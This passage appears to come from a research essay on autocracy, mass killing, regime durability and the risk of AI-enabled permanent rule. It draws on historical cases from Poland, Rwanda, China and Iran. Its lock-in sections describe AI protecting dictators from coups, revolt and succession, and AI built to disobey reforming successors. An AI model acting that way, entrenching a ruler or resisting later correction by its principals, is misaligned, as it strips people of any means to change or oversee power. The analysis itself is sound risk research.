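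Suppose a leader has a rival whose supporters run several provinces. A direct attack would unite those supporters, so the leader instead raises militias and sets them on some outside group, including in the rival's provinces. Local officials must help, stand aside or resist. Those who resist reveal their loyalties, and the militias can kill them one by one. The others find it safer to go along. Once the rival has lost his local support, the leader can remove him. In Rwanda in 1994, officials from a reformist Hutu faction at first organised their districts against the killing of Tutsis. Militias then moved in from neighbouring districts, and within two weeks the extremists controlled all of the Hutu state.

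This theory can be tested against ideology because the two imply different timing for mass killing. An ideologue who wants to survive should deal with his rivals first and begin mass killing once he is secure. A zealot who ignores his own safety should carry it out whether or not he has rivals, and should be overthrown or killed more often. If mass killing is a weapon against rivals, it should begin when the leader is least secure, purges should follow, and he should be safer afterwards.

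Van der Maat tested these predictions on non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2004. He excluded massacres meant to deprive guerrillas of civilian support, which left only twelve outbreaks of mass killing. Six of them followed a coup, an attempted coup or rumours of one, although such events occurred in only 11 per cent of the years he studied. Leaders purged powerful rivals in half of the years of mass killing and in 13 per cent of other years. Leaders who began a mass killing were also less likely than similar leaders who did not to be dead or in prison within five years.

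The results fit the theory well, but they rest on very few cases. Three of the twelve outbreaks happened under Mao, and one of those is the Great Leap Forward, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats as an accident. Ideology could also produce the same timing, because colleagues often fall out over doctrine, and a leader who sees traitors among the peasants will probably see them in his cabinet. Only about 2 per cent of the years with signs of a power struggle led to mass killing, so something else must explain why most leaders fight their rivals by other means. An exclusionary ideology is a good candidate, since it singles out victims and makes people willing to kill them.

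Cambodia shows how the two causes, rivalry and ideology, can combine. Pol Pot singled out the Northwest, a rival's region, for rice seizures, and people there starved. By 1979 he had purged the leaders of five of the country's six zones. Rivalry may therefore explain much of when and where people died. But it does not easily explain why his forces hunted down the few remaining ethnic Vietnamese, who could hardly have helped anyone overthrow him. Ideology may explain much of who was killed.

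The explanations are easiest to separate in the case of a leader with an extreme ideology and no serious rivals. Hitler comes close, though he falls outside van der Maat's period. He had his main rivals in the Nazi movement murdered in 1934, and he began the systematic extermination of Europe's Jews in 1941, when he was near the height of his power. A ruler with AI dominance would also have no rivals to fear. He would have no reason for the kind of killing that van der Maat describes, but if he shared Hitler's aims, his security would make them easier to carry out.

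## How do ethnonationalist and universalist regimes treat foreign populations?

About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, and fewer than 2 per cent live in Russia. If either state achieved AI dominance, most of the people in its power would be foreigners. Improving every foreigner's life by a given amount would raise average wellbeing worldwide nearly five times as much as doing the same for every Chinese citizen, and more than fifty times as much as doing the same for every Russian citizen. Growth rates and most death tolls reflect how a regime treats its own population, which is a small part of what would matter.

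An ethnonationalist regime, such as Nazi Germany, values a people that it defines by descent. A universalist regime, such as the Soviet Union (at least officially), claims that its doctrine is true for all humanity and lets outsiders join by converting or conforming.

Universalists have more reason to expand than ethnonationalists. If they think everyone should live under communism or God's law, they may conquer a country that poses no threat and then change how its people live. Ethnonationalists have less reason to interfere with distant people, but also less reason to care what happens to them, and outsiders can't join the favored ethnic group by changing their beliefs.

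One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* applies this distinction to AI. A Chinese AI might consider Confucian thought best for China and leave foreigners to philosophies it considers inferior, which would also keep them weak. An American AI might consider democracy right for everyone, and treat the Taliban as a problem to solve even if the Taliban never dealt with America again. The commenter prefers American values, but worries that people who think their values are universal are more likely to end up ruling the world.

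Ethnonationalists expand when they want land or when people they regard as kin live across a border, but they find it harder than universalists do to recruit foreigners. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that ethnonationalists from different countries often fight each other, whereas communists at their peak governed more than a third of humanity. A state with AI dominance would not need foreign recruits, so this weakness would no longer limit ethnonationalists.

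### Poland under Hitler and Stalin

Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in September 1939 and divided it roughly in half. This allows an unusually direct comparison, though the eastern half was poorer and had many more Ukrainians and Belarusians.

For nearly two years, from 1939 to 1941, Soviet rule in occupied Poland was at least as deadly as German rule. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates in *Who was worse, Hitler or Stalin?* (The New York Review of Books, 2011) that each regime killed about 100,000 Polish civilians in this period. The Soviet zone had 13.5 million of Poland's roughly 35 million inhabitants, so its death rate was about 60 per cent higher than the German zone's.

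According to Granville's (2003) review, *Occupation by a Spoiler State*, the historian Jan Gross went further in his book on the Soviet zone, concluding that the Soviets caused more suffering than the Germans in this period, counting deaths, deportations and lost property. Gross estimated that the Germans killed about 120,000 people, and argued that the Soviets killed nearly as many in just two episodes, the murder of Polish prisoners of war in 1940 and the emptying of prisons in 1941. Snyder's figures for what appear to be the same episodes add up to fewer than 32,000, so Snyder's estimate of rough equality seems safer.

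The Soviets chose their victims differently from the Germans, going after officers, officials, landowners and people whose neighbours had denounced them. They also staged elections and made the inhabitants Soviet citizens. Granville reports that Soviet soldiers showed less racial contempt than the Germans, and that a saying went round that everyone in the Soviet Union had been in jail, was in jail or would be. Soviet officials treated Poles brutally, but much as they treated their own people.

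German officials sorted people by descent. They judged that only a million of the 8.53 million Poles in the territory Germany had annexed were fit to become German. These figures come from the economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, which reprints part of his history of the Nazi economy.

After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, the death tolls diverged enormously. The Institute of National Remembrance's *So many people to remember* (2020), from the Polish state body that investigates Nazi and communist crimes, gives these figures for the whole war:

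| Occupier | Polish citizens killed |
|---|---|
| Germany, 1939–45 | 3 million Jews and 2.4–2.6 million others |
| Soviet Union, 1939–41 and 1944–45 | 150,000 |

Germany held more of the country for longer, but that cannot explain a difference of more than thirty to one.

The most relevant comparison for AI dominance is what each regime did, or planned to do, after winning. In July 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, approved a version of Generalplan Ost, a plan for colonising eastern Europe. According to Tooze, the plan required removing 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians and 64 per cent of Ukrainians. By the end of the year, officials were discussing the "physical annihilation" of whole populations. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, says the planners meant to expel 31 million people to western Siberia and replace them with ten million Germans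 and ethnic Germans.

The Soviet Union won the war and dominated Poland for more than forty years. Russian and Polish communists killed tens of thousands of people before the terror eased in the mid-1950s, according to the Institute of National Remembrance, and continued to use torture and assassination afterwards. But Poles kept their language, their universities and a state that was at least nominally theirs. Poland's population grew from about 24 million in 1946 to about 38 million in 1989.

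This comparison covers only two regimes, both extreme. Hitler also wanted Polish farmland for German settlers, while Stalin wanted an obedient neighbour. An ethnonationalist government that did not want the land might never have invaded.

### Communists who killed by nationality

Snyder points out that Stalin began the first ethnic killing campaigns in interwar Europe. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot 247,157 people in operations against national minorities, including 111,091 accused of spying for Poland. Terry Martin's *Origins of Soviet Ethnic Cleansing* (1998) lists at least nine nationalities that the state targeted between 1935 and 1938, from Poles and Finns in the west to Koreans in the far east.

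Stalin deported entire peoples during World War II. According to *Repressed peoples in the Soviet Union*, an article in EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, the state sent 1.1 million people, including the Chechens and the Crimean Tatars, to Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia in 1943 and 1944. It deported even the Communist party members and Red Army veterans from these peoples, so joining the universalist cause did not protect them.

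Martin attributes Soviet ethnic cleansing to leaders' fear of foreign influence. Soviet leaders had supported minority schools and institutions partly to win over members of the same nationalities in neighbouring countries. According to a passage from Martin on the website Russia's Periphery, they turned to ethnic cleansing after deciding that these cross-border ties were more useful to foreign enemies than to them. On this account, Soviet leaders considered the minorities disloyal, whereas the Nazis considered Poles inferior.

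That made little difference to people while they were being deported, but it affected how the state treated them later. *Enemies within the Gates* (Zimmermann 2022) studies nine groups from which the state forcibly moved 2.8 million people between 1937 and 1944. After Stalin's death, the government cleared five groups and let them go home, but kept the other four in internal exile until the Soviet Union collapsed. A government can decide that a nationality has become loyal, whereas ancestry is fixed. If Martin is right, AI dominance would also remove much of the motive for such deportations, because no foreign enemy could threaten the state through its minorities. However, a leader as suspicious as Stalin might find other reasons to deport people.

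The Khmer Rouge were also communists, but they treated ethnic Vietnamese much as an extreme ethnonationalist regime would. They expelled most of the Vietnamese in 1975 and later killed those who had stayed. In some mixed families, they killed the children of Vietnamese mothers but spared those of Vietnamese fathers, because they traced ethnicity through the mother. In 2018, a UN-backed tribunal convicted two of the regime's surviving leaders of genocide against the Vietnamese. Classifying the regime by its official doctrine would have missed its aim of national purity.

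*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats ethnonationalism, communism and religious fundamentalism as variations on one mindset, which combines certainty, hatred of an out-group and a willingness to use any means. The regimes of Stalin and Pol Pot are evidence for that view. But Poland's history suggests that the difference between ethnonationalist and universalist regimes still matters for people who are prepared to submit. Most Poles could survive under Soviet rule by obeying, whereas German planners intended to remove them however they behaved.

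Some universalist rulers have preferred that their subjects not convert. The early Muslim caliphates taxed non-Muslims at a special rate, and some governors discouraged conversion, or kept charging converts that rate, because each conversion reduced their revenue. The Ottomans also taxed Christians and Jews more heavily, while letting them run many of their own affairs, and much of the Balkans was still Christian after centuries of Ottoman rule. Tax revenue was only one reason for this tolerance, but a ruler with a fully automated economy would no longer have that reason.

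### Stories about whom a state is for

Straus, in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), asked why more African conflicts have not ended in genocide as Rwanda's did. He compared Rwanda and Sudan with Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal, where existing theories would also have predicted genocide but none took place. He drew partly on a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005. His main explanation is the founding narrative, his term for the story leaders tell about whom the state exists for.

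Rwanda's presidents described their state as the achievement of a revolution by the Hutu majority, and Sudan's rulers defined their nation as Arab and Islamic. Leaders in Mali and Senegal emphasised dialogue and pluralism, and Côte d'Ivoire's first president welcomed immigrants and presented their work as part of the country's success. In a war, a leader who has said that the state belongs to one group can easily portray all members of another as the enemy, while one who has said that it belongs to everyone has more reason to fight only the rebels and negotiate with the rest. When separatists revolted in Mali and Senegal, soldiers killed civilians in both countries, but the governments eventually negotiated.

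In *Killing Campaigns*, a summary of the project, Straus also writes that leaders are more willing to use mass violence when a war seems to threaten their survival, and less willing when they have an economic reason for restraint. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa exports, for example, relied heavily on migrants' labour.

With only five countries, these influences are hard to separate. Rwanda's government faced a rebel army that could capture the capital, while the rebels in Senegal never came close. The evidence is also uneven. The review *Scott Straus, Making and Unmaking Nations* notes that Straus conducted interviews in the countries that avoided genocide but relied on other scholars' work for Sudan.

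Côte d'Ivoire is an ambiguous case because its politicians abandoned the inclusive narrative in the 1990s and began to question whether many northerners were really Ivorian. Two civil wars followed, with ethnic killings but no genocide. The older narrative may have retained some influence, but Straus himself has argued that regional organisations played a central role in managing the crisis of 2010–11. No outside organisation could restrain a state with AI dominance.

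If Straus is right, how a regime describes its nation predicts more than its leaders' ethnic group, which Harff had found predictive. But the narratives he studied are about people inside the country. Senegal's leaders, for example, could welcome every religion and language in Senegal without having any view about people in other countries.

### China in Xinjiang and abroad

Minorities make up about 9 per cent of China's population, or 125 million people, and the government describes the country as multi-ethnic. Some critics nevertheless see its treatment of Uyghurs since 2017 as Han ethnonationalism. Police chose people for detention largely by ethnicity and religion, and the government limited Uyghur births while encouraging other citizens to have more children.

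Others see it as forced assimilation. The camps taught Mandarin and loyalty to the party, boarding schools separated children from Uyghur-speaking homes, and the government's campaign to make religion more "Chinese" also affects Han Christians. The government calls its policy counter-terrorism and points to attacks such as the one in 2014 at Kunming railway station, where a group with knives killed 31 people. Such attacks don't explain the scale of the detentions or the birth limits.

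China's treatment of Uyghurs probably reflects a wish to assimilate them more than a wish to exclude them by descent, because the government has put so much effort into turning them into loyal Mandarin speakers. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* fears that a Chinese AI might kill everyone who isn't Han, arguing that the only other significant ethnic group in China is in camps. But China has several other minorities of similar size, as someone points out in reply. For decades the government also allowed most minorities to have more children than the Han. This record gives little reason to fear extermination, although it is compatible with indifference to foreigners.

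China's official doctrine is that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs, a principle it adopted in an agreement with India in 1954. Mao broke this principle by supporting communist rebels across South-East Asia. Since the 1980s, China has mostly dealt with whichever government is in power and has not required its partners to become communist.

A sympathetic reading is that Chinese leaders remember foreign domination and sincerely think each country should follow its own path. Sceptics reply that China uses the doctrine mainly to protect itself from criticism and ignores it whenever Chinese interests are at stake. China restricted trade with Lithuania after Taiwan opened an office there under its own name in 2021, and it has pressed other governments to send back Uyghurs who fled. Thailand deported forty of them in 2025.

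Both readings fit a government that insists on obedience in whatever it considers its own affairs but otherwise cares little how foreigners live. China already counts Taiwan, with its 23 million people, among its own affairs, and the danger for foreigners would then depend on how far it extended that definition once nobody could object.

### Russia and the people it claims

Vladimir Putin argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. This claim includes Ukrainians in his nation, but he uses it to deny that they have a right to a state outside Russia's control. In occupied areas, officials have pressed people to take Russian passports and replaced the Ukrainian school curriculum. In 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia.

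Russia's treatment of Ukrainians looks like ethnonationalism if Putin's aim is to reunite people of common descent. But Russia has well over a hundred ethnic groups, and Buryats and Chechens have fought for it in Ukraine, so he may care more about obedience to Moscow than about ancestry. His defenders say he was responding to NATO's expansion, which might help explain the invasion but not why Russia would give Ukrainian children to Russian families.

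Whether Putin's narrative is read as ethnic or imperial, Ukrainians are in more danger from Russia than Kenyans are, because Russia's leaders regard Ukrainians as belonging to Russia. Unlike the inclusive narratives that Straus studied, which accepted minorities as they were, Putin's requires Ukrainians to stop being a separate nation, and Russia punishes those who refuse.

### Neglect, tribute or removal

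Suppose a dominant regime hardly cares about foreigners at all. It might ignore them, make them work or pay for its benefit, or remove them to use their land. Removal would serve its interests if

L > K + T + G

Here L is the value to the regime of the land and resources the foreigners occupy, K is the cost of removing them, T is the tribute the regime would lose by removing them, and G is what it would pay to avoid harming them.

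Within two years, Nazi plans for Poland shifted from exploiting Poles' labor to removing most of them. In a memorandum of May 1940, which appears in the University of Oregon's *The Barbarossa Decrees (1941)*, Himmler described the future Poles as "a leaderless people of laborers" who would build roads and work in quarries for Germany. He promised that they would eat better than they had under Polish rule. *The Holocaust Chronicle* quotes his plans to teach them to count to 500, write their names and believe that God wanted them to obey Germans, but he saw no need for them to read. By 1942 he had approved the plan to remove most of them.

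The SS tested that plan in the Zamość region, as Tooze describes. Officials separated Poles who could work, sent children to live with old people in villages whose Jewish inhabitants the Germans had already murdered, and sent those they considered most dangerous to Auschwitz and Majdanek. Tens of thousands of people fled to the forests, and armed resistance tied down thousands of German police and soldiers. The SS gave up in the summer of 1943. K had turned out to be very high. T was also high because Germany needed Polish workers for its war economy.

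Superhuman AI would reduce both a regime's need for foreign labor and a foreign population's ability to resist removal. Machines could do work such as quarrying, and people hiding in forests could not hold out against them for long. The outcome would then depend on how much the regime wanted the land and how much goodwill it had toward the people living there. It might have little use for the land if it could get all the energy and minerals it wanted from deserts, the seabed or space, and even slight goodwill would then be enough to prevent removal. It would want the land much more if it sought living space for its own people, as the Nazis did.

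Neglect would be far better than removal because billions of people could go on living roughly as they do now, although many would lose their export markets. They would also miss most of AI's potential benefits, such as cures for diseases that the dominant state had eliminated at home.

However, the state could not neglect foreign populations completely, because staying dominant would require it to stop everyone else from building a rival AI. That would probably mean monitoring data centres, chip factories and some research in every country. Even a government that sincerely believed in non-interference would have to do this, and foreigners could not stop it from interfering in other ways.

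## Which kinds of regime last, and could AI make them permanent?

How much harm or good a regime does depends on how long it lasts. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, while the Soviet Communist Party held power for seventy-four.

Autocracies have ended, or changed radically, in several ways. China changed course after Mao died. Yugoslavia broke down over the succession, because Tito left it a presidency that rotated among its regions, and the country began to split apart eleven years after his death. Army officers overthrew Libya's king in 1969, a popular revolt drove Zine El Abidine Ben Ali out of Tunisia in 2011, and the Allies destroyed Hitler's regime in war. Economic failure helped bring down Suharto, who resigned during a financial crisis in 1998. In the Soviet Union, the rulers' own beliefs changed, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms ended the system.

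Regimes often survive the loss of a leader. When Islamist gunmen killed Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, in 1981, his deputy Hosni Mubarak took over and the same group stayed in power. According to Geddes and colleagues, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy.

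### How long each type has lasted

Military regimes are the most fragile. Between 1946 and 2010, about 13 per cent collapsed each year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. At those rates, half of military regimes would be gone after five years, and half of monarchies after thirty-four. Party and personalist regimes are in between. When Geddes first published her classification in 1999, she estimated that military regimes lasted roughly nine years on average, personalist regimes fifteen and single-party regimes twenty-three. Monarchies look durable partly because weaker ones, such as those in Egypt and Iraq, fell early, and the survivors are mostly small, oil-rich states.

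Officers who give up power can return to the army, so they often negotiate their exit when the economy fails or mass protests break out. They also overthrow each other, and a military ruler has a 16 to 20 per cent chance of losing office in any year. In a party regime, a politician who loses one power struggle can hope to win the next, so he has a reason to stay loyal.

Personalist regimes seldom outlive their leaders, and these leaders have the most to fear from losing power. After losing it, 69 per cent of personalist rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of party regimes. Even when democracy followed, 64 per cent of personalist rulers met one of these fates, compared with 20 per cent of party leaders. A personalist ruler therefore has an especially strong motive to use AI to make himself impossible to remove.

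*Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) finds that concentrating power in one man makes military-led dictatorships last longer and party-led ones fall sooner. If that applies to China, Xi Jinping may have shortened his party's rule by removing the checks on himself.

### Regimes born in revolution

*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) argues that regimes that began in a violent social revolution are typically resilient. In June 1941, for example, as German armies broke through the Soviet defences, Stalin withdrew to his country house. By one account, when a few Politburo members came uninvited, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They left him in charge, and the Soviet regime lasted another fifty years. Levitsky and Way define revolution more strictly than Colgan does. They require a mass movement from outside the state to overthrow the old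 rulers, and the old army and police to collapse, which excludes coups such as Gaddafi's.

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), by Levitsky, Way, Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey, counts only twenty revolutionary regimes among more than 350 autocracies since 1900. It estimates that 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of others. Revolutionary autocracies last nearly forty years on average and others about fifteen, according to the article's figures as reported in Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*. The difference remains after controls for income, growth, oil and whether a party, an army, a family or one man rules.

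In their explanation, a revolutionary regime provokes resistance at home and abroad by seizing land or attacking religion, and this often leads to war. The war may destroy the regime, as it did in Cambodia. A regime that survives emerges from the war with a united leadership, a large and loyal security force, and few independent organisations left to oppose it. As a result, its leaders rarely defect, its officers rarely attempt coups, and its opponents struggle to organise protests. Cuba's regime survived even though the economy shrank by about a third after Soviet support ended.

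With only twenty cases, a few early failures can change the percentage noticeably. The 71 per cent appears to leave out revolutionary governments in Finland and Hungary that fell within months. Of all twenty, thirteen have now lasted thirty years, or 65 per cent. Regimes that did not begin in revolution can also last. North Korea, where Soviet occupiers installed the ruling party, is not on the list but has lasted since 1948.

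Revolutions, too, produce different kinds of regime. Blattman and colleagues report that some scholars find revolutions lead to personal rule, while others find they lead to strong institutions. Clarke, Meng and Paine (2025) argue that either can happen, depending on the coalition that made the revolution. Vietnam and Iran suggest why the coalition might matter. Vietnam's communists won as a disciplined party and could fill the state with their own members, whereas Iran's clerics came to power alongside liberals and leftists and spent years crushing them. Research summarised by V-Dem, an institute that measures democracy, also finds that both the number and the diversity of a regime's supporters affect its survival.

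AI could give a regime much of this strength without a revolution. The Chinese Communist Party fought for two decades before it controlled a loyal national army, but a kleptocrat with intent-aligned machines could have one as soon as his factories built it, even if nobody believed in his cause.

### When the rulers stop believing

In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) argues that totalitarian regimes have been surprisingly secure despite performing terribly. Stalin and Mao both starved millions of people, yet ruled until they died. Reform came later, under better conditions, from new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for the system.

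Caplan considers succession the main weakness of totalitarian rule. He thinks later leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact with the outside world, as Albania did, but it then misses new ideas and may fall so far behind that a neighbour can conquer it easily. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because there would be no foreign countries for its leaders to envy or to threaten it if it stagnated. Ordinary authoritarian regimes face a milder version of the dilemma, since many give their citizens a decent life and have less to hide.

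Caplan expected better surveillance to do little to help totalitarian regimes last, because he thought the real threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. In a post for Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

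The evidence for this account is thin, and Caplan himself treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one observation. He may also separate belief from economics too sharply. Soviet leaders in the 1980s had seen both richer economies abroad and stagnation at home, so economic failure probably helped change their minds.

### The argument for AI lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

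The institution would first have to preserve its goal exactly. Human founders pass on their aims through successors who misunderstand or reject them, but computers can compare copies and correct errors. If each of three copies has an independent probability p of corruption, the probability that most of them are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 per cent, this is 0.03 per cent. With five copies it falls to about 0.001 per cent. Storing the copies on different continents prevents a local disaster from destroying them all.

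Even a perfectly preserved text can become ambiguous as the world changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal in an AI that has discussed it at length with the founders. Whenever a hard case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of that AI and ask it for a ruling.

The institution would also need agents to carry out the rulings. AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose ambitions have brought down past regimes. These systems would have to keep learning, which might gradually change their goals. To limit this, the institution could reset them often and have copies exposed to less new information check their work. A very cautious institution could forbid whole lines of philosophy or stop technological progress.

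Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. Assigning an AI to watch every person would take only a small part of an automated economy's output. Much less surveillance might be enough if it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space to do so. Alien civilisations aside, Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a regime that accepted complete stagnation would meet few surprises.

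### Which endings AI would prevent

A state with AI dominance could prevent most of the events that have ended autocracies so far, but different regimes would benefit from different protections.

| Ending | How AI could prevent it | Regimes that would gain most |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI that keeps following his instructions | Personalist regimes |
| Failed succession | Security forces that obey only the chosen heir | Personalist regimes and monarchies |
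| Coup | Machines in place of soldiers | Military and personalist regimes |
| Revolt | Constant surveillance, and police who never refuse an order | Kleptocracies and other unpopular regimes |
| Defeat in war | Overwhelming military superiority | Revolutionary regimes, which make many enemies |
| Economic failure | Production that does not depend on willing workers | Kleptocracies and revolutionary regimes |
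| Change of belief among the rulers | AI that screens out doubters or refuses to obey them | Revolutionary regimes and theocracies |

AI protection against coups could transform the regimes that had it. A junta whose machines did all the fighting would no longer need an officer corps, and the general who controlled the machines could ignore his colleagues. In a party regime, the effect would depend on whom the AI obeyed. Leading Soviet communists removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 with the help of the secret police, which they could not have done if the police had been machines that obeyed only him.

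Preventing one ending also matters less if others remain. If the yearly risks are small and constant, a regime's expected life in years is approximately

1 / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

where each r is the yearly probability of one kind of ending. Suppose a regime faces a 6 per cent risk of a coup, 3 per cent of a revolt, 1 per cent of defeat in war and 1 per cent of reform by its own leaders. It can expect to last about nine years. Without coups it would last twenty, and with only the risk of reform left it would last a hundred. To last ten thousand years, it would have to reduce that last risk to one in ten thousand.

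Estimates of the effect of ageing may differ so much because some dictators face far fewer other threats than others. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power in some other way first. Stalin and Mao had eliminated nearly every other threat, so a cure for ageing could have extended the rule of dictators like them by centuries.

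A regime's end is hardest to prevent when it comes from a change in the rulers' own beliefs, because intent-aligned AI follows its operator's new wishes as readily as the old ones. If the Politburo had possessed such AI in 1985, the AI would have helped Gorbachev carry out his reforms. A ruler who wanted to prevent such a change would have to build AI that disobeyed his successors, and perhaps himself, if they tried to reform the regime.

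### How lock-in could fail

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every way an AI's goals might drift. Majority votes among copies work only if the copies fail independently, but systems with the same design could share a flaw. A centralised state might also be vulnerable to a single cyberattack.

The regimes that most want to be permanent may be bad at achieving it. People rarely bring bad news to rulers they fear, so engineers who doubted that a dictator's AI was loyal might keep quiet. Rulers can also ignore clear warnings. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. The engineers' silence would not necessarily free anyone, however. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people failed to align advanced AI, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge.

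Rival powers are another obstacle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the world. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would help other countries catch up too quickly. If he is right, foreign armies and foreign examples would continue to threaten autocracies. A state with AI dominance would have overcome this obstacle, but it would still have to keep its lead.

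Rulers may also be reluctant to commit themselves permanently. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution whose goal they could never change, but reply that lock-in could happen gradually, with a regime first securing itself for decades and later for centuries. Even a 1 per cent chance each year of making a permanent commitment would add up to a 95 per cent chance within three centuries. This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but rulers who felt completely secure might see less need for such a commitment.

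Plans for permanent rule have often failed because of heredity. A participant in the online debate *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* doubts that any oppressive system could last a hundred generations, because genetic chance soon makes heirs unlike the founder. Someone replies that a world government could use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile. A regime that relied on AI would also depend much less on what its founder's descendants were like.

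### A ruler, an institution or a doctrine

A personalist ruler would most likely use AI to lock in his own rule. Mobutu, for example, had no doctrine he would have wanted to impose on Zaire after his death. An AI working for him would have protected his power and wealth, but his policies could still have changed with his mood. A monarch might extend the same protection to his family line.

An institutionalised party has more reason to lock in its rules for choosing leaders and making decisions. The AI would obey whoever held certain offices, and those people could still learn from mistakes and replace each other. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to stabilise an institution so that it can change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. A party could treat debate in its central committee as one of those processes, although ordinary citizens would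 still have no say.

Revolutionary founders often fear that their heirs will betray the cause, which gives them a reason to lock in a doctrine. Theocratic rulers may have a similar reason if they believe scripture has already settled the important questions. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace Egypt's many gods with one, but Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion after he died. AI that kept enforcing his wishes after his death could have prevented that.

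These are only loose tendencies. A dictator who believes that only he can interpret a doctrine correctly may lock in his own authority and keep the right to reinterpret the doctrine. Caplan also notes that the founders of totalitarian regimes are usually sincere, but that leaders later care more about keeping control than about remaking human nature. An old revolutionary regime, such as China's, might therefore preserve the party and let the doctrine change.

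The choice of what AI protects could have made an enormous difference in China in 1976. If medicine had kept Mao alive and AI had protected his rule, he might still be in power. If AI had protected only the party's rules, Deng Xiaoping could still have risen to the top and let peasants leave the collective farms. If AI had enforced Mao's doctrine, the collective farms would have remained even if Deng had won over the entire Politburo.

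## Are religious regimes more likely to fix their values for good?

Theocracies seem to have a stronger reason than other autocracies to make their values permanent. The argument has three steps:

1. A theocracy takes its values from a text or revelation that it considers final.
2. It treats any revision of those values as an error or a sin.
3. If it had the means, it would therefore make them permanent and stop anyone from reconsidering them.

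*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* illustrates the argument with an imagined leader of a theocratic state who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands of people. Some researchers hope that an AI could do what its operator would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't help. If the leader believes revelation is complete, new knowledge gives him no reason to change his mind, and his ideal self may be more devout rather than more open-minded. In an interview quoted in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly said he expects some people to want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it".

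Many ordinary believers are just as certain. In surveys that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites, more than half of Iranians and more than 90 per cent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. But a government has to apply its scripture to matters the text never mentions, such as customs duties and conscription, so somebody has to decide what the text implies.

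### One verse, several readings

A verse of the Quran tells believers to obey God, the Messenger and "those in authority among you". Ayatollah Khomeini, who led Iran's 1979 revolution, took "those in authority" to include Islamic jurists and concluded that a jurist should govern. His reading reversed the consensus of Shia commentators, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Constitution of the Islamic Republic*. *Theocratic Secularism* argues that for more than 1,300 years orthodox Shia doctrine had forbidden religious leaders to take over government while they awaited the return of the twelfth imam, their hidden leader. The dissident cleric Mohsen Kadivar also rejects Khomeini's interpretation, according to Iran 1400's *Wilāyat al-faqīh*.

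Until about the early 1960s, Khomeini accepted a constitutional monarchy as long as jurists supervised its laws, according to *Ayatollah Khomeini’s Political Theory & Public Interest* (2020). The verse stayed the same throughout, so a regime can sincerely call a text final and still change its interpretation of what the text demands.

### Khomeini's ruling of 1988

Article 4 of Iran's constitution, in the text published by the Foundation for Iranian Studies, requires every law to meet Islamic criteria and lets the jurists on the Guardian Council decide whether it does. In the 1980s the council vetoed bills to redistribute land, nationalise foreign trade and protect workers, because it thought they violated Islamic rules on property and contracts. The speaker of parliament twice asked Khomeini to overrule the council.

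On 1 January 1988 the president, Ali Khamenei, said in a sermon that an Islamic government "has its authority within the framework of God's religious laws". The Los Angeles Times' *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran* describes how Khomeini rebuked him. In an open letter, reproduced in Iran Data Portal's *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988), Khomeini wrote that government takes precedence over prayer, fasting and the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca. He said it could close mosques, cancel religiously valid contracts with its own citizens and suspend the hajj for as long as the interests of Islam or the country required. He argued that a government bound by ordinary religious law could not take a house to build a road, conscript soldiers or control prices.

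A month later he appointed what became known as the Expediency Council to settle disputes between parliament and the Guardian Council. The Guardian Council's six jurists sit on it, but it decides by simple majority, so the other members can approve a law the jurists consider un-Islamic.

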